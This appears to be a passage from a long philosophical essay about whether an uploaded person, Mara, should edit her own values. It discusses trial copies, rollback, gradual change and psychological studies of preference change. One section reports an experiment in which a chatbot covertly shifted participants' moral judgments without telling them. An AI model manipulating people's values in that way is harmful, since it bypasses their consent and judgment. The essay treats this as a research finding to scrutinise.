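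Her memory might mislead her, though. Danaher (2014), in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*, sets out Agar's view that people reconstruct memories of their own lives using whatever mental resources they have when they remember. Someone who spent a contented year ignoring her friends might remember it as a sad one once she loves them again. A diary kept during that year would help her check her memory.

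With witnesses like these, Mara could solve much of the problem of knowledge. She might replace her 3 with a 4 or a 1, and she would have much better evidence for the new number. But she couldn't learn from the trial whose values should decide.

### What happens to the copy afterwards

When the trial ends, there is one more person than before, and the obvious way to clear up is to delete her. Chalmers's remarks about identical twins suggest how bad this would be for her. He says that if someone killed him and preserved a perfect twin, he would die, and the twin's survival might be some consolation but no more. The copy could say the same about Mara's survival. The copy has even more to lose than a perfect twin would, because her year of memories and her passion for mathematics, which Mara doesn't share, would disappear with her.

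Mara agreed to the plan beforehand, and the copy remembers agreeing. But the copy now has a life that she rates at 10, and it isn't clear that an agreement made before she existed separately gives anyone the right to end it. Agar raises a related worry about testing treatments for ageing. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he expects that few healthy and comfortable people would volunteer, so researchers would end up paying the poor and desperate to take the risks. Mara would instead create a person to take the risks for her.

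Storing the copy instead of deleting her makes little difference if nobody ever starts her again. Changing her values back would spare her life, but she would object to that too, because she now rates the unedited life at 1.

Mara's plans for the copy would also affect the evidence. If the copy expects to be deleted unless Mara likes her report, the copy has a strong reason to praise the edit. Mara would get more trustworthy answers by promising in advance that the copy could go on living whatever she reported.

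That promise would change the choice, because someone with Mara's memories would be living the mathematical life whether or not Mara chose it too. If Mara just wanted the proofs to exist, she could have them and keep her friends. She and the copy would have little to quarrel over, since the copy doesn't much want the friends. The arrangement would help Mara less if she wanted to do the mathematics herself. She would also have to use her current values to decide whether to create the copy.

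### A way back that nobody wants to take

Mara might prefer to take the edit herself and keep the option of reversing it. She could roll back to a saved state from before the edit, but she would lose every memory formed since. Or a second edit could restore her old values and leave her memories intact. Rolling back after a weekend would be like losing a weekend to illness. Rolling back after thirty years would wipe out most of what the edited Mara thought of as her life.

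Either method would let Mara go back, which people who make Ullmann-Margalit's big decisions can't do. But neither would reverse anything outside Mara. A friend she had ignored for ten years would still remember it, and might not answer if she called.

A more basic difficulty is that someone has to ask for the reversal. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar (2013) describes the "rational irreversibility" of some transformative changes. The pod people, for example, would have no reason to accept a cure. Likewise, the edited Mara would have no reason to ask for her old values back.

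Mara could promise beforehand to come back, but the promise might not matter much to her afterwards. Davies reports that Agar expects radically enhanced people to care less about keeping their links with the past, however committed to them they were before. Mara's edit is much milder than the changes Agar has in mind, but it weakens her attachment to the people she would be coming back to.

How useful it is to be able to undo the edit therefore depends on who can undo it. Suppose Mara takes the edit and, a year later, someone decides whether it stands. As before, there are three possible cases, in which the edited life is worth 8, 3 or −2 by her present values. For simplicity, suppose the edited Mara would rate it at 10 in every case, and whoever decides knows which case is true. The table ignores any value lost during the year itself.

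| Who or what decides | When the edit stands | Expected value by Mara's present values | Expected value by the edited Mara's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited Mara | Always | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| A fixed rule that reverses all of the −2 cases and half of the 3 cases | Half the time | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| The unedited Mara, started from her saved file | Only when it is worth 8 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

If the edited Mara decides whether to undo the edit, the option to undo it is worth nothing by Mara's present values. She expects 3, as she did when the edit was permanent, so she should still decline. If the unedited Mara decides, she expects 5.6, as she did with a trial copy, so she should go ahead. The edited Mara would rank the three arrangements in the opposite order. Choosing who decides therefore raises the question of authority again.

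The edited Mara is at least a good judge of whether the edit has gone wrong. If the −2 case were so bleak that she hated it too, she would ask to go back, and the expected value by Mara's present values would rise from 3 to 0.2 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.4. That is still less than the 5 she gets by not editing, but an ordinary undo button does protect her against outcomes she would reject both before and after the edit.

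Mara's saved file can't decide anything until someone runs it, and then there are two Maras again. The saved Mara seems the natural judge if, as Agar (2018) argues in *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, attitudes held before a transformative change should have priority. But she has not lived through the edited year, so she has to rely on the edited Mara's account of it, just as she would have relied on a trial copy. She also has a personal stake in the decision, because somebody may switch her off if she lets the edit stand.

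Fixing a rule beforehand avoids leaving the decision to someone with a stake in the result. Mara might instruct the technician to restore her old values if she speaks to her friends fewer than ten times in the year. But the technician would have to apply the rule even when it made no sense, such as if her friends had all moved to a research station with no telephone. The rule would also reflect only the values of the person who wrote it. If the edited Mara protested, the technician would have to choose between her earlier and later selves, like the wife of Parfit's nobleman.

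Someone would still have to choose a default under the seemingly fairer rule that both Maras must agree, and that default would decide the outcome whenever they disagreed. If both must agree before anyone reverses the edit, it will stand, because the edited Mara will refuse. If both must agree before anyone keeps it, the technician will reverse it, because the unedited Mara will refuse unless the edited life has turned out unexpectedly well.

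*Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (Agar, 2014) offers a test that could break the tie in some cases. Agar explains that parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasive the child is, because the adult the child becomes will be better informed and might reject the choice. In his view, adults have authority over the direction of their lives because they have certain rational capacities, even when they use them badly. This test would favour the saved Mara if an edit had damaged her ability to reason, and the edited Mara if it had repaired a serious defect in her reasoning. The edit she is considering does neither, so both Maras pass the test.

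Agar adds that a child's future adult self has this authority only because the child is going to grow up, and that the same would be true of the future selves of adults who expected radical cognitive enhancement. Adults who don't expect it, he says, can reject the authority of an enhanced self, and needn't care if it would think their marriages or their love of Jane Austen worthless. This doesn't help settle a dispute over rollback, because each Mara will have authority if she is the one who continues, and they are arguing about which of them should continue.

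### Changing a little at a time

Mara could avoid a sudden break by taking the edit in small steps, as Blackford recommends for radical enhancement. He thinks people have to reach it through moderate enhancements, pausing repeatedly to assess their situation and decide whether to continue. At any given time, he thinks, they may be able to justify only cautious first steps. When nobody can specify the risks, people can do little except limit how bad the worst outcome could be, judged by their current values.

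Small steps would make the problem of knowledge much easier for Mara. After a step that moved her a twentieth of the way, she would know from experience what it was like to care slightly less about her friends. The next step would take her only a little further in the same direction. She would still have to watch for sudden effects, because equal steps wouldn't weaken a friendship evenly. One small change might stop her from returning calls.

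Mara's friends could help her notice that she is changing. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, discusses patients who have electrodes stimulating their brains to treat Parkinson's disease and other disorders. Some of these patients find that they have new traits and can't tell whether the traits come from themselves or from the device. One remedy he reports is to ask friends and family how the patient has changed. Mara's friends would hardly be neutral, but they would probably notice her growing colder before she did.

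Brennan's main argument is that people could reach radical enhancement through a series of moderate enhancements. He finds Agar's case against radical enhancement compelling for adults who have never been enhanced. But if one generation improved its abilities moderately, the new level would become normal, and the next generation could improve moderately on that. After enough generations, people would have abilities far beyond the present human range, although no one would have gone through a radical change.

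To guarantee this, Brennan requires the effect of a person's enhancements to be moderate compared with her own baseline, which he would measure when she was at least two years old. Later generations would therefore have to receive some of their enhancements before birth or in early childhood. He admits that this will disappoint most transhumanists, because the radical enhancement they want would take so long that they probably wouldn't benefit from it themselves.

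Brennan's rule would stop Mara from changing her values a great deal through small steps, because she is one person with one baseline and the rule measures her total change from there. She might try to get round it by making a new copy at each step and calling it a new person with a new baseline. But if that were allowed, the rule would no longer limit anything.

A series of small changes can transform someone even if no single change would. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that everyday experiences can add up to a transformation as great as any caused by one dramatic event. They want to widen Paul's idea to include changes that people never chose, many of them gradual. They mention a case from the philosopher Miranda Fricker that seems to fit. A person who repeatedly suffers injustice and oppression may lose confidence in her own beliefs and abilities,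 even if no single incident caused the loss.

Their argument also applies to an upload who declines every edit. Thirty years of ordinary life may change Mara a good deal. If she saved a copy of her state today, the copy might eventually be closer to her present values than she is.

Making a change gradually doesn't in itself make it better. Danaher asked Agar why people couldn't move slowly to a radically enhanced state, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Agar agreed that sudden changes are more frightening, but pointed out that people have reason to prevent dementia whether it arrives overnight or over ten years. Dementia is an easy case because it destroys abilities that almost everyone values. Mara's different selves disagree about whether the end result is bad, and small steps can keep them from noticing that they disagree.

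### Five acceptable steps to an unacceptable place

Suppose Mara's values lie on a scale from 0, her present balance between friends and mathematics, to 100, caring only about mathematics. Suppose also that, wherever she is on the scale, she would accept a move of 5 points but reject any move of more than 20.

The present Mara would refuse a single edit that took her to 25, but if the technician offers her 5 points, she accepts. The self at 5 accepts another 5, and so do the selves at 10, 15 and 20. Mara is now at 25, and none of her selves thought her own step was too large, because each moved only 5 points. If the offers continue, twenty steps in all will take her to 100.

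The present Mara might have avoided this by looking ahead, but foresight can also keep her from making a change she would accept. Suppose every self can predict how the later ones will choose. Each accepts a step if it will lead to a final position within 20 points of her own, and refusing a step ends the series. If there are five steps on offer, the self at 5 is willing to end up at 25, and so is every self after her. The present Mara predicts that the first step will lead to 25, so she refuses it and stays at 0, even though she would have accepted a move to 10.

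If the technician offers six steps, the full series ends at 30. The self at 5 will find that too far and stop, so the present Mara can safely take the first step, and she ends at 5. By the same reasoning, she ends at 20 with nine steps and at 0 with ten. How much she changes therefore depends on how many edits the technician happens to offer, and that number is a poor reason for her to become one person rather than another.

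### Fixing a limit in advance

The present Mara needs a way to take some of the steps without committing herself to the rest. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one, using a variation on the story of Gandhi and the murder pill. In this version, each pill makes Gandhi only 1% less reluctant to murder, and someone offers him a million dollars for every pill he takes. He could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives, and with 99% of his reluctance he would hardly behave differently. Perhaps he would be willing to take five pills, because he is sure that he would still act as a pacifist at 95%. But the Gandhi at 95% decides about the sixth pill, and he is comfortable going down to 90%.

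The post recommends choosing a stopping point before taking the first pill. Gandhi could swear to take only five. If he didn't trust himself, he could hand a friend the things he valued most, with instructions to destroy them all if he ever swallowed a sixth pill. He would collect five million dollars and remain a pacifist. If Mara fixed her limit at 20, she could take four steps and stop, even if the technician offered more.

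When Mara reached her limit, she would be tempted to move it. Gandhi at 95% also believes in limits, but he would like to set his at 90%. Similarly, Mara at 20 would be content with a limit of 40. It would seem to her that she had cared too much about her school friends when she set the old one.

A limit is easier to keep if it already stands out from the alternatives. In the post's example, a man playing a computer game has work in the morning. He can decide to stop at midnight because he knows that if he plays past midnight, he will probably play all night. A limit of 12:10 would be harder to keep because nothing sets that time apart from the minutes around it. A limit of twenty points on a scale of values is more like 12:10. Mara might do better to stop at the first sign that she would let a friend go to hospital alone, a sign that both she and the friend would notice.

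An upload could also enforce a limit more strictly than Gandhi could. Mara could have the technician lock her values at 20, so that no later self could change them without a key. She might give the key to a friend, or have the technician start her saved self and ask whether to unlock them. Whoever held the key would face the same difficulties as whoever controlled the rollback.

Setting a permanent lock would also mean assuming that the present Mara had nothing to learn. Blackford points out that people now welcome many changes in values, such as the weakening of sexual taboos and of old reasons for going to war. Earlier generations might have prevented these changes if they had foreseen them. Unlike them, a saved Mara with a permanent veto would have the power to block such changes.

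She could allow for this by deciding in advance what would count as a reason to move the limit. She might agree now that a later self could go on to 25 if, after the first four steps, her friends were coping well and had grown closer to one another. It wouldn't be enough for the self at 20 to say she loved mathematics more, because the edits would have made her say that anyway.

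## Experiments on predicting and recognising a changed self

Nobody has run an experiment in which people choose a lasting change to what they care about most. Researchers can't produce such a change on demand, and an ethics committee would probably stop them if they could. Psychologists have instead asked people to forecast their feelings, imagine being changed, or judge how much a change matters, and a few have tried to shift people's opinions slightly. These studies show some of the ways Mara's predictions and judgments about the edit could go wrong, but not what would happen to her.

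### Forecasts of feeling

Paul claims that people can't imagine outcomes of a kind they have never experienced. If so, they should be worse at predicting how they will feel after, say, having a first child than after something they have been through before. In *Transformative experiences, cognitive modelling and affective forecasting*, Mathony and Messerli (2024) checked this against existing research on affective forecasting. In this research, people predict how happy or unhappy an event will make them, and researchers compare the predictions with how those people later feel.

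In their poster on the work, Mathony and Messerli describe sorting 84 studies into two groups, according to whether the experience studied was transformative in Paul's sense. They measured error with Hedges's g, which here gives the gap between forecast and actual feelings in standard deviations. The average error was 0.705 for transformative experiences and 0.696 for the others. The difference was 0.009, and they had decided to treat any difference smaller than 0.24 as negligible.

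People were equally bad at both kinds of forecast, expecting the events to affect their happiness more than they did. Mathony and Messerli suggest that the same biases distort both, and that remembering an experience helps less than one might expect because the memory is inaccurate too. Part of the error may also come from how the questions are worded. Someone who forecasts how she will feel if her candidate loses is thinking about the election, but researchers may later ask how she feels in general, when she is thinking about something else.

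Villiger takes the result as a reason to doubt that transformative outcomes are a special problem for rational choice. It is a good reason if the supposed problem is that people can't reliably forecast their happiness. But the result depends heavily on how the events were sorted, because the same divorce could change one person's core preferences and leave another's alone. Paul also asks for much more than a forecast of happiness, which someone could make without any idea of what the life will be like.

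A bigger difficulty for Mara is that these studies score a forecast by how people feel after the event, with whatever values they have by then. If she forecast the edited Mara's happiness perfectly, she could make the 10 in the bottom row of her table more accurate, but not the 3. By this standard, the future patient in Paul's lobotomy example could make an excellent forecast by predicting that he would be content.

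### Grapes, durians and new senses

The psychologists Samuel Zimmerman and Tomer Ullman built a model of how people forecast an unfamiliar experience by reasoning from similar things. In their example, someone who has eaten green grapes and green broccoli sees a yellow, grape-like fruit for the first time at a market.

The model arranges foods in a tree, with food at the top, then categories such as fruit, then sub-categories such as grapes, then particular varieties. Each level sets expectations for the one below. Within a sub-category, shape and taste vary little but colour varies a lot, so the yellow fruit's shape, unlike its colour, is good evidence of its taste. The shopper concludes that it is probably a grape, that it will taste like the green ones, and that he will like it about as much. The model can also add a new branch at any level if the object is a new kind of fruit or an entirely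 new kind of food.

For a durian, which has few close relatives on the tree, the shopper could add a term for novelty, because he might enjoy or dislike discovering a new category regardless of how the fruit tastes. That term would represent Paul's revelatory value.

Zimmerman and Ullman set most of the model's numbers by hand and didn't compare its predictions with people's, so their work shows only that such reasoning can be done coherently. They say the model would work poorly for someone trading one sense for a new one, because nothing nearby on the tree would help. Mara's edit is closer to the grape example, since she has already had weeks of mathematical absorption. But in the model, the shopper's liking for sweetness stays the same while he finds out how sweet the fruit is, and Mara's edit changes the liking itself.

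### Ten imaginary offers

In *Modal Prospection*, Paul, McCoy and Ullman asked people to make far-fetched choices that they were unlikely to have an answer ready for. They surveyed 500 American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and 365 philosophers, from graduate students to faculty. Each person considered ten offers. One was Paul's vampire bite. Another was a tour of the universe with friendly aliens, with no return to Earth and no contact with anyone on it. A third was a brain chip that would add a new sense and permanently remove taste.

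On average, the online workers accepted 4.1 of the ten offers and the philosophers accepted 3.8. The philosophers were about three times as likely to take the chip. In both groups, people who were older, happier or had more children accepted slightly fewer offers, and single people accepted more. Many of those who refused wrote that they would have gone if they had no partner or children. They seem to have judged the offers largely by what they already cared about, as people would if they thought that present values should decide.

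People were also very sure of their answers. Among those who declined an offer, median confidence was 96 out of 100 for the online workers and 80 for the philosophers. Those who accepted were a little less sure. Such confidence is odd if nobody can assign a value to becoming a vampire, but people may just not notice when they are guessing. The survey can't test whether the confidence was justified, because no respondent could become a vampire and compare the experience with their answer.

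Paul and colleagues were more interested in what people learned. They think a person can't observe her deepest values directly, and instead learns what she cares about by running something like a simulator on herself, the same one she uses to predict other people. About 75% of the online workers and 53% of the philosophers said the survey had taught them something about themselves. Several were surprised by how cautious they were, or by how much their relationships mattered to them. Respondents were as likely to learn something from refusing an offer as from accepting it.

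This suggests an easy exercise for Mara. If she imagines in detail ordering the edit and finds that she can't go through with it, she has learned something about her present values, and she might raise her 5 or lower her 3. She would learn less about the edited Mara, because she would still be imagining the edit as the person she is now.

It would be an even worse guide to what other uploads would do. Respondents' guesses about how many others would accept an offer were wrong by about 20 percentage points on average, and they leaned towards their own answers. Online workers who would leave with the aliens guessed that about 50% of people would, while those who would stay guessed about 30%. The true figure was 28%.

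### Pressing a button to want something else

Zimmerman and Ullman came closest to Mara's question. They asked people whether they would change their own preferences, though the change was imaginary and, in most of the experiments, lasted only five minutes. Participants imagined two doors, one with a mildly painful electric shock behind it and the other with a fluffy puppy to pet. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the puppy at about 70 and the shock at about −65. Before opening a door, they could press a button that would change them. A different group of online workers considered each version of the button.

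| What the button would do for five minutes | People | Would press it |
|---|---|---|
| Make petting the puppy 20 points more pleasant | 79 | 71% |
| Make the shock more pleasant than the puppy | 64 | 48% |
| Make them certain, without evidence, that the puppy was behind the left door | 64 | 38% |

Nearly three in ten people turned down the first button, even though it seemed to have no downside. One wrote, "I don't want it to be enhanced, it's like taking a drug." The second button offered more pleasure than the puppy, but from something people currently disliked, and about half refused it.

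Zimmerman and Ullman explain the second result with a weighted average of present and changed preferences, the same sum that Pettigrew recommends to Mara. Suppose the button would raise a person's rating of the shock from −65 to 90, which is 20 points above the puppy's rating. The changed self would then choose the shock. If the present self has a weight of α, pressing the button is worth 90(1 − α) − 65α = 90 − 155α. Not pressing it is worth 70, the puppy's rating, so the person should press if α is below about 0.13. Zimmerman and Ullman estimate from the data that α is about 0.1.

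It would be reckless to apply so low a weight to Mara's choice. If she gave her present self a weight of 0.1, the edited life would score 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3 against 5, and she should easily accept the edit. But people may be relaxed about wanting an electric shock for five minutes because they will be themselves again afterwards. The estimate also assumes that everyone has roughly the same weight. Zimmerman and Ullman mention that the population might be a mixture, with about 90% ignoring their present preferences and 10% considering nothing else. In that case, about 90% should have pressed the button. A mixture that fitted the result would have to be nearer half and half, and an average weight of 0.1 would then describe hardly anyone.

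The third button changed a belief. Becoming certain about the left door would not have made anyone more likely to get the puppy, so a person who trusted her present beliefs should have been indifferent, but most people refused to press it. Zimmerman and Ullman suggest that people see preferences as partly arbitrary but think they hold their beliefs for reasons. That seems right, and it fits Pettigrew's decision to average a person's utilities but leave her present credences unchanged. However, the evidence for a difference between the two buttons is weak. Zimmerman and Ullman say 32% pressed the third button, but they also report that 24 of 64 people did, which is 38%. With the second figure, the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance.

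In a fourth experiment, Zimmerman and Ullman described a device that would make people either more intelligent and less happy, or less intelligent and happier. Of the 107 people whose choices they report, 54 wanted no change, 30 chose happiness and 23 chose intelligence. If people picked the happiest self available, they would all have chosen to be less intelligent. One participant who chose no change wrote, "I am the way I am for a reason." Zimmerman and Ullman add a term to their model for how much a person likes or dislikes becoming different, whatever the difference is.

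A term like this could matter to Mara. If she dislikes being changed, whatever the change, and her figure of 3 covers only the friendships and the proofs, the true figure is lower. But intelligence is an ability, not a value, and Zimmerman and Ullman deliberately left moral traits out of the experiment because choosing to change them may be right or wrong in itself.

### Which changes make someone a different person

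In five experiments published in 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people thought a change in moral traits would affect someone's identity more than a change in any other mental faculty. Memories, especially of one's own life, also mattered a good deal. Perception mattered about as little as purely physical traits.

By this standard Mara's edit is a mixed case. It keeps all her memories, and a new passion for proofs isn't a moral change, but the edit also changes her loyalty to her friends, which is probably a moral trait. Her friends might say afterwards that she wasn't Mara any more, even though most of her mind was unchanged. They would mean that her core personality had changed, which leaves open whether she had literally become someone else.

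The direction of a change matters too. Zimmerman and Ullman asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how different they would be if they became more or less intelligent. Participants thought that losing intelligence would change them more than gaining the same amount. Sarah Molouki and colleagues (2020) connect such results with people's theories of how they develop. Most people expect and hope to improve, so an improvement fits how they already see themselves developing, and may even feel like becoming more fully who they are, while a decline conflicts with that view.

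People's preferences also correlate with how big a change seems to them. In the intelligence experiment, people who chose to become happier but less intelligent thought that losing intelligence would change them less than people who chose the opposite did. The experiment doesn't show whether they wanted the change because it seemed small, or whether it seemed small because they wanted it.

The second possibility would be a problem for any theory that gives a later self less weight the less she resembles the present one. If Mara disliked the edit, she would see the edited Mara as a stranger and give her opinion very little weight, whereas if she liked it, she would see the same edited Mara as a more mathematical version of herself. She would think she was judging resemblance when she was partly consulting her present values a second time. The edited Mara could make the same mistake looking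 back, by regarding her indifference to her old friends as growing up.

Mara could guard against this by deciding how much of "herself" lay in her memories, her loyalty and her sense of humour before she knew which edit was on offer. She could then check the specification against her answers.

### Conversations with an artificial future self

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave people facing real decisions something a little like an interview with a trial copy. The researchers recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were each unsure about a decision, such as whether to go to medical school or law school. Most of the decisions were about education, work or where to live. Participants answered questions about their lives and hopes, and supplied a photograph and a voice recording. The researchers aged the face by thirty years, cloned the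 voice, and had a language model write memories of a life in which the person had taken one of the options. Participants then talked with this simulated older self for at least seven minutes.

A control group thought the decision over in their usual way. The other participants met a future self who had chosen option A, one who had chosen option B, both, or both plus a third who had chosen option C, which the system generated from the person's stated goals. For someone deciding between medicine and engineering, option C might be a professorship in bioengineering.

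Among people who met both future selves, 34% switched between A and B, compared with 11% of the control group. When the system added a third self, 20% ended up preferring the new option, compared with 3% of the control group who moved to something other than A or B. Meeting only one future self had a weaker effect. About 18% of people who met only A's future self moved to A, against 8% of the control group, and the figures for B were 15% and 5%. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call these effects significant in their abstract, but the p-values were 0.068 and 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

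The result for option C is less striking than it looks, because nobody suggested a third option to the control group. A sentence on the screen suggesting one might have worked nearly as well as an elderly bioengineer with the participant's own voice. The researchers also recorded which option people preferred immediately afterwards, but not what they later did. People who had changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through.

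There is also no sign that people chose better. The language model had no information about how the person's life would actually go, and the researchers had it describe a realistic but good version of each path. Every future self was therefore pleased with the choice. Paul's vampires are pleased with theirs too, but they have better grounds because they have experienced the result. The conversations also didn't bring people closer to their future selves than ordinary reflection did. The sense of connection grew by similar amounts in every group, including the control group.

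The researchers built the future selves from what participants said they wanted, so those selves also had the participants' present hopes. The edited Mara would want something else. Like the language model trained on a diary, a simulation of this kind only imitates a person. If a company offered Mara a chat with one before she ordered the edit, the chat would be advertising. An edited copy of Mara would at least be describing a life she had lived.

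Participants sensibly rated the future self's account of concrete achievements and overall satisfaction most valuable, closely followed by its account of meaning and purpose. They put less value on how realistic the future self looked.

### Opinions moved by a chatbot

The experiments so far did not change people's values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to shift people's moral judgments without telling them. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who was poor at her job. Participants rated each behaviour from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the behaviour again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the behaviours a third time.

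For four of the eight cases, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the person's rating. If the first rating was above 5, it raised mitigating points, such as the pressure on the manager. If the first rating was below 5, it raised points about harm and responsibility. For the other four cases, a different chatbot made small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs.

| Conversation | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
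|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved by about half a point towards leniency and by more than a point towards strictness, and these shifts remained two weeks later. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew, but the differences between the second and third ratings were too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

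The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people give them a second time, with or without a chatbot. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at the small-talk cases that had started above and below 5. These hardly moved during the session, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the small-talk cases that had started above 5 fell as well, while the ones the chatbot had argued about stayed roughly level, which narrowed the difference between them. The persuasion probably lasted, but the experiment gives only weak evidence of how much of it did.

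The paper also says that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, citing as evidence that they rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But a person can notice that someone is trying to change her mind and still like him, and Teng and colleagues don't report asking participants directly whether they had noticed.

Even if the shift was lasting and unnoticed, it may not have been a change in values. Someone who moves the manager's rating from 7.5 to 7 may care about fairness as much as before, but have realised that the manager was in a difficult position. The chatbot worked by offering considerations, whereas Mara's edit would change her values directly. Mara would also be choosing the change herself. The participants agreed to talk to a chatbot, but did not agree to be persuaded by it.

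Researchers could partly separate learning from mere alteration by telling participants afterwards what the chatbot's instructions had been, then asking for the ratings again. People who had learned something about the manager would have a reason to keep their new rating. If most participants went back to their old rating, that would suggest the chatbot had changed their views without teaching them anything.

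## Surveys of people whose values changed

Starting a career, moving abroad or having a child can change a person more than five minutes with a chatbot, and researchers have surveyed thousands of people who have done these things. Their answers are hard to interpret because the same change in a rating can have different causes. Suppose a migrant rates her life at 5 out of 10 when she arrives and at 7 three years later. She may have come to care about different things. She may be using the scale differently because she now compares herself with other newcomers rather than with her sister at home. Or she may have adapted to her circumstances by learning the language and finding a decent job, while her values and her use of the scale stayed the same. Her rating rises by 2 points in every case, but only a change in what she cares about would resemble Mara's edit.

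### Choosing a life that already fits

Pettigrew's Aneri expects police training to make her value conformity more. In introducing her, Pettigrew cites work by the psychologist Anat Bardi, whose team studied real police trainees. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues asked whether people choose settings that suit their values or whether their values change to suit the setting. Participants rated the importance of ten broad values, including conformity, power (authority over others) and self-direction (thinking and acting independently).

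English police trainees in their second week, before they had worked alongside experienced officers, already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other Britons their age. Nine months later, none of the ten values measured had changed significantly. Only 39 trainees answered both times, so the study could easily have missed a small shift, and nine months is a short part of a career. Still, the study gives Aneri no evidence for her prediction. If she is like these recruits, the job appeals to her partly because she already has values that suit it.

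The same thing happened with 131 psychology students and 65 business students, whom the researchers questioned at the start of each year of a three-year degree. In their first month, the psychology students already cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than the business students. The gap didn't grow measurably over the next two years.

The students may have adopted the values that went with their degree to justify having chosen it. To check, Bardi and colleagues questioned 107 prospective students 8 to 11 months before their courses began, and found much the same gap. But all of them felt quite or completely sure of their choice, so some could already have begun justifying it.

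Migration did seem to change people's values. The researchers followed 151 Poles from their first three months in Britain until 18 months later, and their overall pattern of values moved closer to the British one. Pettigrew relies on Bardi's research when he says that emigrating changes people's values to fit their new society. Only two individual values changed significantly, though, and those changes don't fit his claim very well. In the table, 0 is the average importance a person gives to all her values.

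| Value | People in Poland | Migrants on arrival | Migrants 18 months later | People in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Power | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.93 |

When they arrived, the migrants valued self-direction almost as much as British people did, and later they valued it more than British people did. They initially cared less about power than people in either country, so when they began to care more about it, they moved closer to both the British and Polish averages. British influence could explain this, but so could a return to normal after an unusual few months. Bardi and colleagues suggest that self-direction may have risen because the migrants had more opportunities to act independently, in which case their values changed because they were adapting to new circumstances.

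The sample also left out 40 people who had gone back to Poland by the last survey. Some may have returned because British life didn't suit them, in which case the results would overstate how well migrants adjusted.

To correct for one kind of change in scale use, Bardi and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from all her ratings. Someone who raises every rating by the same amount then shows no change. But suppose Mara rates friendship at 6 and mathematics at 4 before an edit, and both at 4 afterwards. Her average falls from 5 to 4, so her corrected score for mathematics rises from −1 to 0, even though she cares about mathematics as much as before. The method measures priorities, so it can't show whether someone has come to care more about one thing or less about everything else.

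People's values also change without any dramatic event. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years. For each value, they measured how well people kept their positions relative to one another, with a correlation of 1 meaning that nobody changed places. The correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Someone who cared unusually strongly about tradition at 22 probably still did at 30, but people's relative positions had shifted a good deal.

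Mood may be part of the reason. In *Happiness may Shape What We Value*, Ye, Bardi and Ng (2025) tracked students in mainland China, Hong Kong and Britain as they started university to find out whether values affect well-being or the reverse. If happiness alters values, an edit that made Mara happier might then change values that its specification never mentioned.

### Parents who would choose differently

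Pollsters have asked parents more directly about the choice itself. Most recently, IPOL (2026), a polling group at the University of Iowa, surveyed 1,000 American adults in February and March 2026. Among the parents, 6.0% said they would have no children if they had to do it over, while 29.8% said they would have more. When an Iowa newspaper asked the same question in 1981, 2.2% of parents said they would have no children, although that poll covered just one state.

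Other surveys give somewhat different figures:

| Survey | What parents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013, aged over 45 | Would have no children if they could do it again | 7% |
| Germany, 2016 | Fully agreed that they would not want children if choosing again | 8% |
| Germany, 2016 | Rather agreed with the same statement | 11% |
| Poland, two studies published in 2021 | Would choose a life without children | 10–13% |
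| Britain | Currently regret having children | 8% |
| Britain, separate survey | Would not have children if they could do it again | 4% |
| Canada, early 2023 | Would not choose to become a parent again | 10.2% |

Piotrowski's *How many parents regret having children* (2021) reports the earlier American and German figures. Piotrowski also ran the Polish studies, which had 1,175 and 1,280 participants. Their results are taken from Science Norway's *How many people actually regret having children?* The British figures are from YouGov. Ivanski's *I love my children but, if I could go back in time* (2026) surveyed 462 Canadian parents. With a sample that small, sampling error alone means the true rate of regret could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%. In October 2026, Mamamia's *The thing many parents feel but are scared to say out loud* gave a range of roughly 5 to 14% across studies, with up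 to 29% of parents sometimes regretting having children.

The results depend heavily on how the question is worded and which answers are counted. Twice as many British parents said they regretted having children as said they wouldn't do it again, so some people evidently use "regret" for a feeling that wouldn't change their decision. In Germany, the figure is 8% or 19%, depending on whether "rather agree" is counted.

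YouGov also found that regret varied with age and was lowest among parents over 55, at 6%. These parents may have come to value family more. They may be judging parenthood as a whole, while parents of toddlers are judging their current circumstances. Or they may have adapted, which is easier once children sleep through the night and eventually move out. They also grew up at a different time and may never have had the same values as younger parents. Only a study that followed the same parents for decades could begin to separate these explanations.

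Ivanski also studied two small groups, of 38 and 59 people, recruited mainly through online communities for regretful parents. Many described losing their sense of who they were. In the Canadian survey, parents with more regrets felt much less free to run their own lives and identified slightly less with being a parent. This suggests that someone may have a child expecting to acquire a parent's values but acquire none of them, or too few to enjoy being a parent. The philosophical examples leave out this possibility. Mara would avoid this risk if her edit were reliable.

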